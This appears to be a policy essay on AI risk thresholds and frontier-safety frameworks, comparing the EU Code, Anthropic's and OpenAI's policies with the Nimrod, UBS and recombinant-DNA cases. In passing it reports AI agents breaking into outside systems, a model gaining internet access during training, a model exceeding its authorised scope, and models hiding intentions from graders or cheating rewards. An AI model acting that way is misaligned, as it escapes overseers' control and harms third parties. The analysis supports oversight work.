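Open-ended testing can reveal dangers that nobody has listed, but its record in 2026 is mixed. In a later assessment, Anthropic conceded that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added a test that gives the model a hacking task with no permitted solution, to see whether it breaks the rules. This is a sensible addition, but it covers a danger Anthropic now knows about. OpenAI's agents became more dangerous when many of them worked together on impossible tasks for a long time, so a tester who examined one agent for an afternoon would probably have missed the problem.

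Outside testers might notice what employees overlook. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. One, Apollo Research, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that they get less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. The assessors arrived four months after the break-in, so they cannot show whether such a team would have prevented it.

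One company's incident report can prompt others to check their own systems. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and without that disclosure the break-ins might still be unknown. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, noted that the company's earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months and that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have found it. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins either.

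What companies must report depends on how lawmakers define an incident. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) developed eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response and applied them to ten cases. These included espionage by a state-backed group, Russian influence campaigns and an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. Five cases qualified for an international response, two for a milder alert and three for neither. Gomez and colleagues then compared the results with the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 and identified four designs that miss harm.

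| Design of the rule | What it misses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requires confirmed harm | Early warnings | Thieves copy a model's weights but have not yet used them |
| Judges each incident alone | Many small harms with one cause | Users of Grok made about 6,700 sexualised deepfakes an hour at the peak |
| Uses limits that are too vague to apply or very high | Moderate but real harm | A breach harms 10,000 people, but 50 or fewer die or are seriously injured, and the damage is no more than $1 billion |
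| Looks for a distinct event | Continuous harm | Chatbots worsen the mental health of some users over months |

The requirement for confirmed harm would have mattered most at OpenAI. In late May its agents had reached the internet but apparently harmed nobody, so the company would have had nothing to report. Gomez and colleagues include a criterion for near misses, which might have produced an alert. They also propose that a few events, such as a developer losing control of a model, should trigger an immediate response, just as countries must report a single case of smallpox to the World Health Organization. But neither rule would help if the staff who saw the first signs did not recognise their importance.

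EU financial rules address small harms that add up by requiring banks and other financial firms to assess computer incidents with a shared cause together. Under a similar rule, both the deepfakes and the cases of psychological harm met Gomez and colleagues' criteria for escalation. Neither counted as "severe" in any single category on their numerical scale, so escalation depended on a judgement about each group of incidents as a whole.

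The study is small, and the people who designed the criteria also chose the cases and applied them. It does not measure how many false alarms the criteria would raise. Another weakness is that the criteria excluded the ricin plot because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, although investigators often cannot establish AI's role early on.

Continuous harm needs monitoring after release, because there may never be a single incident to report. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for conditions such as psychosis or mania. Many of them would have been ill anyway, so the number alone doesn't show that ChatGPT caused harm. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and investigate when losses exceed a set tolerance. If the share of users at risk rose from 0.07% to 0.08%,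 about 70,000 more people would show these risk factors each week. Tracking the rate could catch that increase, which a rule based on single incidents would miss.

Developers would first have to agree on what to count. OpenAI measures signs of mental illness, while Anthropic measures how often conversations could undermine a user's independence, so nobody can combine or compare their figures. If each company also chose its own normal level, it could treat a harmful rate as normal from the start.

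This kind of monitoring works only while the company runs the model itself. People who download the smallest ESM3 can run it on their own computers, where its developer can't monitor them. The best time to check such a model for danger is before release, but under the EU's compute and language criteria, its developer probably doesn't have to.

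## When meeting the threshold becomes paperwork

Under the Code, the developer sets the limit for its own model, designs the tests, interprets the results and writes the report. The AI Office reads that report with fewer specialists and much less information than the developer has. As a result, compliance can become a formality even when nobody lies.

Suppose a developer must make four judgements to estimate a risk: how many attackers to assume, how hard to push the model in tests, how to count unclear results, and how much credit to give its safeguards. Each has a range of defensible answers. If the developer always picks an answer that makes the risk look 30% lower than a mid-range answer would, its final estimate is 0.7⁴, or 24%, of the estimate that mid-range answers would give. If a reviewer persuades the developer to use the mid-range answer for one of the four, that figure rises only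 to 34%.

Reviewers can check in an afternoon whether a report contains scenarios, tiers and a safety margin. They would have to repeat weeks of tests to find out whether the model is dangerous, using equipment and staff that mostly belong to the developer. So they check the document, and the developer learns which omissions prompt difficult questions. Fixing those omissions brings a visible reward, while looking for unlisted dangers usually turns up nothing and sometimes turns up bad news. Over several years, the reports could improve even as developers put less effort into looking for dangers.

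Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, developed the best-known theory of this process in *The Audit Society* (1997), which examines the spread of auditing through British institutions such as hospitals and universities. Auditors can rarely watch the work itself, so they examine the organisation's system for controlling it, and the organisation starts arranging its affairs to leave records they can check. According to Power, staff may keep the audit paperwork separate from the real work, which goes on as before, or they may begin to do whatever is easiest to record. He also noticed that a failed audit tends to lead to calls for more auditing.

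The theory is difficult to test because a clean audit looks the same whether the organisation is safe or merely well documented, and the difference often becomes clear only after a disaster. The two cases below are known in detail because they ended badly, so they show how the process works but are little evidence of how common it is.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, refuelled in mid-air on its way to a mission over Afghanistan. Eleven minutes later the crew received a fire warning, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The aircraft exploded within minutes, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling and caught fire on a hot-air duct.

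The Nimrod had a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system's hazards are under control. British military rules had required one since September 2002. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases of the work, a Ministry of Defence project team did the third, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work cost £400,000 in total. The government then asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate, and he published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

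According to the safety case, the Nimrod was safe. But BAE had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified" (the Review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*). At the handover meetings, BAE deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left unfinished. One of these was Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot duct. The project team later rated H73 "Tolerable", although fuel could reach a 400-degree pipe in a compartment with no fire suppression. QinetiQ signed off BAE's work without reading any of its reports.

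So the fatal danger was on the list, and the scheme had categories for it. Finding it required no new test or great imagination. In November 2004 the same kind of duct had burst on another Nimrod, which the Review says should have been a "wake up call". But nearly everyone involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe, and treated the safety case as a record of what they already believed. Financial pressure also distracted people. A former senior officer told the Review that by 2004 you had to be on top of your budget to get ahead.

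Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, told nuclear engineers that audits of military safety cases tended to examine process instead of substance. A former railway inspector had earlier testified to a similar problem at the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, saying that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

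Even so, Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable" and wanted the military to keep using them. He recommended making them short, giving the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major part in writing them, and taking them away from industry. Nobody at the Nimrods' home base had helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. The government accepted 80 of the Review's 84 recommendations, according to the UK MAA (2014), the military aviation regulator. The government refused to rename safety cases "risk cases", a change Haddon-Cave had hoped would stop their writers from assuming safety at the outset.

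AI developers meet only part of Haddon-Cave's standard. Their own staff write the frameworks and test the models, so the writers should know the system well. But the developer is also the manufacturer, and Haddon-Cave wanted the regulator and the armed services to take the job over from it.

### Banks' value-at-risk models

Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks faced a stricter check than AI developers do now, because regulators compared the banks' risk estimates with what happened. Each estimate was a value at risk (VaR), the loss that a bank should exceed only on a stated share of days. If a bank's one-day VaR at the 99% level is $100 million, it should lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred. Banks calculated VaR with their own models, largely from past market movements, and it helped determine how much capital they had to hold against losses.

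The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) set out how to check these models. Each quarter, the bank counts its exceptions, the days in the past year on which it lost more than its VaR. An accurate model should average two or three exceptions in 250 trading days.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Supervisor's response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | Normally none |
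| 5 to 9 | Yellow | Asks for more information and will generally require more capital |
| 10 or more | Red | Presumes the model is faulty, requires more capital and may forbid its use |

The Committee knew that the count was a crude test. A model that covers only 97% of days, and so lets through three times as many large losses as it should, still falls in the green zone about 13% of the time. The Committee still preferred a clear but imperfect rule to one based purely on judgement. A later version from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee, keeps the same boundaries. In that version, a bank in the red zone must multiply its risk figure by 2 instead of 1.5, which raises the capital charge by a third.

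A model fitted to calm markets can fail this check suddenly. If daily gains and losses follow a bell curve, the 99% limit lies 2.33 standard deviations below the average. If market swings then triple while the model stays the same, the limit is only 0.78 of the new standard deviations below the average, and losses exceed it on about 22% of days, or about 14 times a quarter.

UBS, the Swiss bank, reported 16 exceptions in a single quarter, evidently the third quarter of 2007, according to FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter*. They were its first since 1998. An accurate model would have produced about 21 exceptions between the start of 1999 and the middle of 2007, so having none was a sign that either the model had been exaggerating the risk of an ordinary day or other income, such as fees, had been hiding trading losses. The Basle Committee had warned about the second problem.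 But the backtest penalises only too many exceptions, so UBS's years without any counted as green.

UBS's risk calculations largely missed its biggest danger. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) reports that the bank held about $50 billion of "super senior" mortgage securities, the slices that would be last to suffer if borrowers defaulted. They had the highest credit rating, and UBS's model treated them as adding almost nothing to value at risk (VaR), so they needed little capital and were left out of key internal risk reports. The reports also left out positions that UBS considered hedged, even where the hedge covered only the first 2% to 4% of losses. UBS based its stress tests on historical statistics and had discarded harsher assumptions as unrealistic. By the middle of 2008, it had written down about $42.8 billion, roughly half of it on super senior securities.

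BAE had concealed unfinished work at Nimrod, whereas UBS's managers and risk controllers trusted their system. The Swiss regulator found no evidence that the managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks for bonuses, or that the risk controllers had seen the danger and ignored it. Internal auditors repeatedly criticised how the investment bank handled its approval procedures but never warned about subprime mortgages, as Power's theory would predict. Meanwhile, a separate research group at UBS was publishing analyses from which a reader could have concluded that the subprime market was getting worse.

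Banks can check their risk models against about 250 trading days of results a year. AI developers have no comparable record, because the catastrophes their tiers cover have not happened. Their closest equivalent to a backtest is the forecast the Code requires of when a model will reach the next tier. Developers face no penalty if that forecast is bad, whereas a bank must hold more capital if its losses exceed its model's estimate on too many days.

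### Evidence from AI developers' frameworks

Nobody has shown that any AI developer's framework was as hollow as the Nimrod safety case. Outsiders have mostly had only the documents to judge, a limitation Power also describes in auditors.

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' arrangements with the Code's requirements. It found no public framework from three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Under the Code, companies should have someone who can assure the board that their risk processes are adequate, but Meta's and xAI's frameworks mentioned no audit function. At OpenAI an internal safety group advises on whether safeguards are good enough, and the company's leaders may reject its advice, though a board committee can overrule them. Under xAI's framework, the benefits of a release might outweigh a risk identified by a benchmark.

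Companies also interpret the criteria that trigger their own assessments. Anthropic ran automated tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 but did not give it a comprehensive assessment, because it judged that the model was not "notably more capable" than its predecessors. That judgement may well have been right, but a developer that wants to avoid a full assessment has a reason to find that a new model is only slightly better.

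MIRI's critique, which three people wrote in their own names, goes further. It examines five frameworks, none later than March 2025, and finds that none states how much risk the company accepts once its safeguards are in place. It also adds words to the companies' sentences to show what they leave out. For example, Meta writes that certain thresholds will "prompt particular measures", and the critique adds that this happens only if Meta's own test results indicate that a model might have reached them. A model that crosses a threshold without the tests detecting it would therefore not prompt those measures.

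The companies have since revised most of these documents, and the Code now requires its signatories to give the AI Office an estimate of each risk. The critique also comes from people who expect disaster from superintelligent AI, so they would be unlikely to accept any figure a company produced. It acknowledges this, but argues that people could at least challenge a published figure. That seems right, since a critic of a framework now often has to guess what level of risk the company had in mind.

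GovAI's October 2026 report finds that companies' biological evaluations are hard to compare and have largely focused on ordinary public releases. Those releases are also the easiest for outsiders to see, though GovAI does not accuse anyone of gaming the rules. Companies pay less consistent attention to trusted access programmes, which give selected users different terms and may materially change the risk. Outsiders also have little view of what a company does internally after a worrying result.

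In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) is more concerned with judgements that look like technical details. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, the model sometimes refused, and OpenAI decided to count each refusal as a success. A model that solves 40 of 100 dangerous tasks, refuses 30 and fails 30 would score 40% if refusals counted as failures, 57% if testers discarded them, and 70% under OpenAI's rule. If the limit were 50%, the treatment of refusals would determine the model's tier. OpenAI chose the cautious option and disclosed it, but its report did not distinguish this decision from ordinary points of method, and no rule required the cautious option.

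Her other examples are choices about release. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor but released the model anyway, saying it would not accept any further loss of monitorability. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AISI before release, and days later promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's life where developers cannot avoid such judgements. Developers would have to report what they decided at each point and why, but the Office would not tell them what to decide. It could then see which company was consistently out of line with the others. As Power would expect, the plan's weakness is that it responds to uninformative documents by asking for another one, which lawyers could fill with stock phrases. It would work best for choices that change a number, because the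 Office could ask a company to recalculate its score under a competitor's rule for refusals, and the company could not answer that request with stock phrases.

### The defence of the Code

In *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025) gives the most detailed answer to these criticisms. He argues that the Code is hard to game because every detailed measure serves a broader commitment, so a company can't comply just by following a measure's wording. Campos founded SaferAI, which rates developers' frameworks and advises companies and governments.

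Campos also expects the Code to draw out details that companies had kept vague. Most of them referred to "bio threats" without describing any scenario, so outsiders couldn't judge whether a threshold suited the danger. The scenarios and risk estimates that the Code requires should change that. An estimate might give a 1% to 10% chance that someone will misuse a model to kill more than a thousand people. He doubts that the public will see such estimates soon, but governments should.

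Setting goals is not enough, though. The Nimrod safety case also had a goal, to find catastrophic hazards and deal with them before they caused an accident, but the people responsible produced paperwork even though they had an independent adviser. Haddon-Cave cites the safety engineer Tim Kelly, who says a safety case needs someone skilled at building the argument and someone skilled at attacking it, and that the attacker is too often missing.

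The Code's best protection is therefore an outside evaluator who tests the model instead of reviewing the report. An evaluator who gets a model to break into a computer knows it can do so, however carefully the developer words its report. This avoids the problem Power identified if evaluators have enough time and access and do not depend on the developer for their next contract. The Code requires such evaluators in most cases, though not for models that resemble earlier ones.

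Written limits also give critics something to enforce, as in the disputes over xAI's rule on dishonesty and Anthropic's limit for "dramatic acceleration". Until August 2026, critics could enforce such limits only through publicity, but the AI Office now has legal powers over companies that supply the EU. Campos guessed in 2025 that companies would have to be fulfilling about three-quarters of the Code's commitments by mid-2026. There seems to be no public count of how many they are fulfilling.

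### Has a threshold ever changed a decision?

A good test of whether a threshold is more than paperwork is whether it has ever changed its owner's actions. Documents alone cannot settle the question. The table lists the best-documented cases in which Anthropic or OpenAI restricted, delayed or stopped something.

| Date | Decision | Apparent cause |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections | Predefined tier, which Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached |
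| August 2025 | OpenAI required extra safeguards before releasing GPT-5's reasoning version | Predefined tier (High) |
| July–August 2026 | Anthropic stopped its cyber tests and paused some training | Break-ins by models under test |
| July–August 2026 | OpenAI paused some training and delayed its largest planned run | The Hugging Face break-in, and the finding that Astra might be Critical |
| September 2026 | OpenAI released Astra with restricted cyber functions | Predefined tier (Critical) |
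| September 2026 | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again | A model gained internet access during training |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal safety tests, with no tier publicly named |

Opus 4 is the clearest case of a predefined tier working. Anthropic had no proof that the model was dangerous, and it probably would not have added the protections when it did if its policy had not required them.

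But Campos points out that ten days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the tier's security standard to exclude threats from insiders. Anthropic said its view of the risk had changed. Campos suspects the company had also found insiders much harder to guard against than expected, though he prefers an open change to a broken promise. If he is right, the tier led Anthropic to finish the protections within reach, but not to delay the model until it could guard against insiders. Nine months later the company dropped its pledge to pause, which would have been far more burdensome to keep.

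In every row where a tier was the main cause, the company released the model with extra safeguards. The only release in the table that a company called off is GPT-6.1 Astra. It was due in October 2026, but in OpenAI's internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The risk closest to these results is loss of control, for which OpenAI has no separate tier.

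The tiers may still have influenced the decision. If GPT-6.1 Astra was at least as good at hacking as its predecessor, the Critical tier would have required strong safeguards, and a model that exceeds its authority is difficult to safeguard. OpenAI has not said whether it reasoned this way. It also had plenty of other reasons to be cautious after its agents attacked another company that summer. On the public evidence, people at OpenAI saw a bad result and decided not to release the model, and they might well have done the same without any framework.

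The table probably understates the effect of thresholds. If a tier prompts a company to build a safeguard a year early, the model comes out on time and nobody sees a changed decision. Companies also rarely announce the models they abandon.

A threshold can change decisions without reducing the danger. UBS repeatedly refused its investment bank's requests for higher risk limits, so the limits did constrain the bank. Over the same period, however, the bank accumulated securities that hardly counted towards them. An AI developer could similarly respond to a risk tier by restricting the public version of a model while its own staff, its automated agents and a few trusted customers went on using the full one. That restriction is useful because it keeps the full model from most criminals, but it would not have prevented the break-ins of 2026, which all happened before release.

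Outsiders could apply the test with more confidence if developers filed dated release plans with the AI Office before they began testing their models. Under the Code, a company explains its decision in the Model Report after the results are in, when it can easily claim that the tier led to a restriction it had always planned.

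## Changing thresholds after they are set, and what can be added to them

A limit restrains a developer only if it is still in force when the developer wants to cross it, so a developer that can rewrite its limits at will is not bound by them. Shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for the tier it was about to apply. The change may have been a sensible correction, but outsiders could not easily tell. Limits still need to be open to revision, because the facts behind them go out of date.

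In METR's sample framework, a model reaches the cyber tier when it can solve eight-hour hacking challenges. If hospitals and power companies began using AI to repair their software, attacks at that level might stop working, and the limit would hold back useful models for no benefit. If criminals got better tools, a model that could solve only four-hour challenges might be dangerous enough to restrict. Either change would be a good reason to move the limit, but a developer has more to gain from noticing the one that justifies raising it.

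### The recombinant-DNA guidelines

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape from a laboratory and infect people. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to hold off on the most worrying experiments. They met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to discuss how to resume, and in June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines, although the research was not known to have harmed anyone.

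The guidelines worked much like AI risk tiers. They sorted experiments by suspected danger and assigned each class a level of physical containment, from P1 (ordinary good laboratory practice) to P4 (a sealed facility like those used for the deadliest germs). They also required many experiments to use a host bacterium too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The NIH banned a few kinds of experiment and could withdraw funding from institutions that broke the rules, but companies followed them voluntarily.

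The evidence for relaxing the rules came mostly from work on one laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12. In 1977, specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that inserting foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn K-12 into a bacterium that could cause an epidemic. NIH scientists then tested a bad case by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into K-12 and exposing mice to the bacteria. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The NIH relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978 and again in 1980, when it moved most experiments with K-12 to the lowest level of containment.

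The NIH's director made these decisions after hearing from an advisory committee and members of the public. He was not neutral, since the NIH exists to fund biology, and the committee at first consisted mainly of scientists. In 1978 the US health secretary enlarged the committee and added more people from fields such as law and ethics. Even with the director's and committee's ties to biology, biologists who found P3 containment a nuisance could not reclassify their own experiments as P2.

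AI developers can copy this way of deciding more easily than the way the NIH gathered evidence. K-12 was the same organism in 1980 as in 1977, so the Falmouth conclusions still applied to it. A reassuring study of one AI model provides much less evidence about its successor, and developers often release the successor before the study is finished.

### Anthropic's version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a version that no longer promises a pause when safeguards are inadequate. One of the three main reasons it gives is that the capability levels it had set in advance turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" (Anthropic, 2026). In biology, its tests could show neither that the risk was low nor that it was high, which gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

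The second reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that governments would respond as models crossed dangerous levels, but policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. The third was that a single company might be unable to build the safeguards for the highest tiers. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, whose top standard for protecting model weights is meant to stop the most capable state attackers. RAND calls that standard "currently not possible". Anthropic had not yet defined its upper tiers and could have made them easy to meet, but it says this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

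Williams and Freund also report the policy's argument that if Anthropic slowed down while less careful rivals did not, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research.

The NIH relaxed its rules because experiments suggested that the bacteria were fairly harmless. Anthropic relaxed its own because tests were inconclusive, governments had not helped and the promised safeguards were too hard to build alone, not because the danger had turned out smaller than it had feared. These may be good reasons for a company to change its plans, but they do not make the same model any safer.

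Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse and now promises to keep them regardless of what its competitors do. It turned some stronger measures, including protecting model weights against theft by governments, into recommendations for the whole industry. It also removed a threshold for AI research. Under the old policy, once a model could fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The remaining threshold is much higher and applies when a model can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.

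In exchange, Anthropic promised to disclose more. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk, and explains why the company decided to proceed. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, such as finding new ways to secure its systems. These goals are not binding, and the company will grade its own progress towards them. An outsider must review a Risk Report only if a model is "highly capable" and Anthropic judges that it has redacted the report significantly. Williams and Freund call the "highly capable" condition a very high bar.

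Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to see it more positively. They thought that an open change was better than a promise the company would not keep, and that no other developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. But they argue that a report admitting unacceptable risk will not alarm the public the way a pause would have, and that other companies may copy the weaker commitments without the added disclosure. They also note that Anthropic could have promised minimum spending on its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of very capable models.

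The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic has given up hard commitments and will rely on arguments it finds reasonable. He still thinks breaking a commitment officially is more honest than breaking it silently later or rewriting the policy just before a release. The timing counts in Anthropic's favour, because the company changed the policy before it had a model that required the upper-tier safeguards.

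Even after dropping the pledge, Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, and said that safety incidents had not influenced the decision, according to InfoCom. But outsiders could not have predicted the delay from the policy, or demanded it.

### Relaxing because a rival has

A marginal-risk clause lets a developer lower its safeguards when a competitor has released, or is about to release, a similarly dangerous model without them. Anthropic's policy has always contained some version of this idea, and Williams and Freund trace how it grew.

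| Version of Anthropic's policy | Effect of rivals' conduct |
|---|---|
| First (2023) | Anthropic might relax in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
| Second | Anthropic might relax if a rival had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0 (2026) | Anthropic starts with weaker safeguards and adopts stronger ones if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead |

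Such clauses make sense if anyone can already download a model that explains how to attack a power grid, because a second company then protects nobody by withholding an equally good one. But withholding can still protect people if the rival could withdraw its model, or if both models have safeguards that sometimes fail. Suppose each model's safeguards have a 90% chance of stopping a given criminal, independently of the others. The criminal has a 10% chance of getting help if there is one model and a 41% chance if there are five, even though each developer could say that its model was no more dangerous than the rest.

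The baseline can also rise with each release. If every new model may add 10% to the existing risk, and each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, the total risk can double after about eight releases without any developer breaking its rule. Comparing each model with a fixed starting point would prevent this.

Anthropic's change of starting point also matters because of how developers respond to one another. If every developer began with strong safeguards and relaxed them only when a rival did, they could all keep them strong, though one careless company could release the rest from their promises. No developer would have to improve if they all began with weak safeguards and waited for the others. Anthropic has partly dealt with this by promising to make a significant effort to match any rival's more effective safeguards that it could adopt at a similar cost, which helps once a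 rival has improved its own. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who choose some of its directors, must also approve a Risk Report if the decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk.

The EU's AI Office was stricter in July 2026. It limited such clauses to exceptional circumstances and, as CADE reports, called for appropriate safeguards. According to the German outlet Digital Magazin, the Office published its account on 3 August and requires strict evidence and procedures, so pointing to competitors is not enough. The outlet adds that a developer must document which rival model it uses as a reference, and that the Office has not settled how to decide whether that model is less safe. CADE mentions neither the documentation requirement nor the unsettled question, and both may be Digital Magazin's own interpretation.

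Without such a method, the word "exceptional" is hard to enforce, because rivals release models every few months and a developer can nearly always find one with weaker safeguards in some respect. Still, the Office's position limits the effect of Anthropic's new policy in Europe. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so loosening the voluntary policy does not by itself loosen the company's obligations to the Commission.

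### OpenAI's unfinished revision

OpenAI has mostly been tightening its practices since August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that on 18 August OpenAI said it would update its Preparedness Framework to combine its safeguards for training and release, and to take more account of the environments models operate in. Both changes respond to the July break-in at Hugging Face, which happened before release and in a badly sealed environment.

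As of early December, OpenAI does not seem to have published the new version, but it has described the changes in separate posts. In September it proposed written safety arguments for training runs, and in November it said it had introduced them. Its internal safety group may review decisions to move a model to the next stage of use, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee those decisions. The word "may" leaves it unclear which decisions the committee will see.

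OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written for Californian and European regulators, has a narrower scope than the new practices. OpenAI wrote in May that its assessment process covers models it has released, and internal models only in some cases, for risks that come from getting around oversight. It promised to update the framework as its processes changed, but it does not appear to have done so.

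New practices matter even if they appear only in blog posts. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's stricter security requirements have caused significant costs and delays to its research. But a reader cannot tell which of the practices described since August are permanent commitments and which the company might drop once its models behave better. It is also unclear who did the work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

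At the end of November, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. According to InfoCom, the industry could raise these limits as confidence in safety techniques grew and human abilities developed. OpenAI wants the criteria for the first limit to focus on whether people can still monitor a model. Setting such criteria in advance is useful because OpenAI has already found monitoring harder as models improve. But the company left open what role governments might have, and outsiders cannot verify its published measurements of progress, which come from its internal code.

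### Telling learning from retreat

A developer that loosens a limit should be able to point to new evidence about the danger. The evidence might show that attacks fail, that a safeguard works or that the original risk estimate was too high. The cost of complying is not evidence about the danger. It might justify accepting more risk, but the developer should then say that it is doing so.

A developer should state beforehand what evidence would persuade it to change a threshold, because it can usually find some evidence for the change it wants. For example, a company might write that it will raise its cyber tier from eight-hour to sixteen-hour challenges if a model at the old limit fails to break into well-defended networks. Outside testers would make 300 independent, realistic attempts with the model, and none could succeed. By the rule of three, that result would put the success rate below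 about 1% with 95% confidence. The company might still design the networks to get this result, so somebody who does not profit from the release should judge whether the test was fair.

| Change | New evidence about the danger | Reasons stated beforehand | Decision-maker other than the beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH relaxes its DNA guidelines, 1978–1980 | Yes | In general terms | Partly |
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge, 2026 | No, mainly about tests, politics and feasibility | Partly, in the clause about rivals | No |
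| OpenAI tightens its controls, 2026 | Yes, from the break-in and tests of Astra | Partly, in the Critical tier | No |

OpenAI does poorly in the last column, but this matters less when a company makes its own rules stricter. A company seldom gains from inventing a danger that delays its products, though it might if the new rule hurt competitors more.

The timing of a change is a better guide to its motive than whether it loosens or tightens the limit. The NIH mostly loosened its rules, with good reason, because it had started from cautious guesses about unknown dangers. But if a company relaxes a limit just as a model is about to exceed it, one should ask whether it would have made the same change a year earlier. A waiting period would make this question less pressing. If looser limits took effect only after six months, a model awaiting release could not benefit unless the company held it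 back. But a mistaken limit would also stay in force for those six months.

*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments, researchers and civil society should not only approve changes to thresholds but also help to set them, as independent institutions do for food and medicines. It cites Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which crossed the company's early-warning level for cyberattacks in spring 2025. Google disclosed this and sped up its work on safeguards, but it alone had set the level and decided how to respond. Newman and colleagues also doubt that industry associations can fill the gap, because the leading developers provide nearly all of their funding.

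Independent limits would still need revising, and they would not fix poor tests or slow checks. The proposals below are meant to make up for those weaknesses while keeping tiers.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, like the Nimrod's, that a system is safe. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases come from older safety-critical industries. The developer starts with a claim, such as "this training run will not harm anyone outside the company", divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed safety cases as one way for developers to explain why a model is safe enough to develop or release.

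With a capability threshold, a developer checks whether a model has failed a particular test. A safety case requires a positive reason to think the model is safe, so a developer whose test is saturated has to find other evidence. This requirement is the main advantage of a safety case over a tier, and it directly addresses the problem of outdated tests. A safety case can also help with unimagined risks if reviewers are free to challenge any part of the argument. It does little about incentives because the developer normally writes it, as the manufacturer did for the Nimrod.

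In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new levels of ability bring complexities that aviation and nuclear engineers do not face. The guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the model's later use. The Indian Express summarises them in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

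The first part concerns what the model learns. Developers should clean their training tasks and adjust the automatic graders so that a model earns no reward for cheating. They should track whether the model recognises tests, and set levels of test recognition that would block progress. Graders should not see the model's written reasoning, because a model might learn to hide its intentions from them. The second part concerns containment. Developers should use partly trained versions of the model to attack the sandbox that holds it and every service it can reach. In the third part, a monitor watches the run, alerts a person on call and can pause it automatically.

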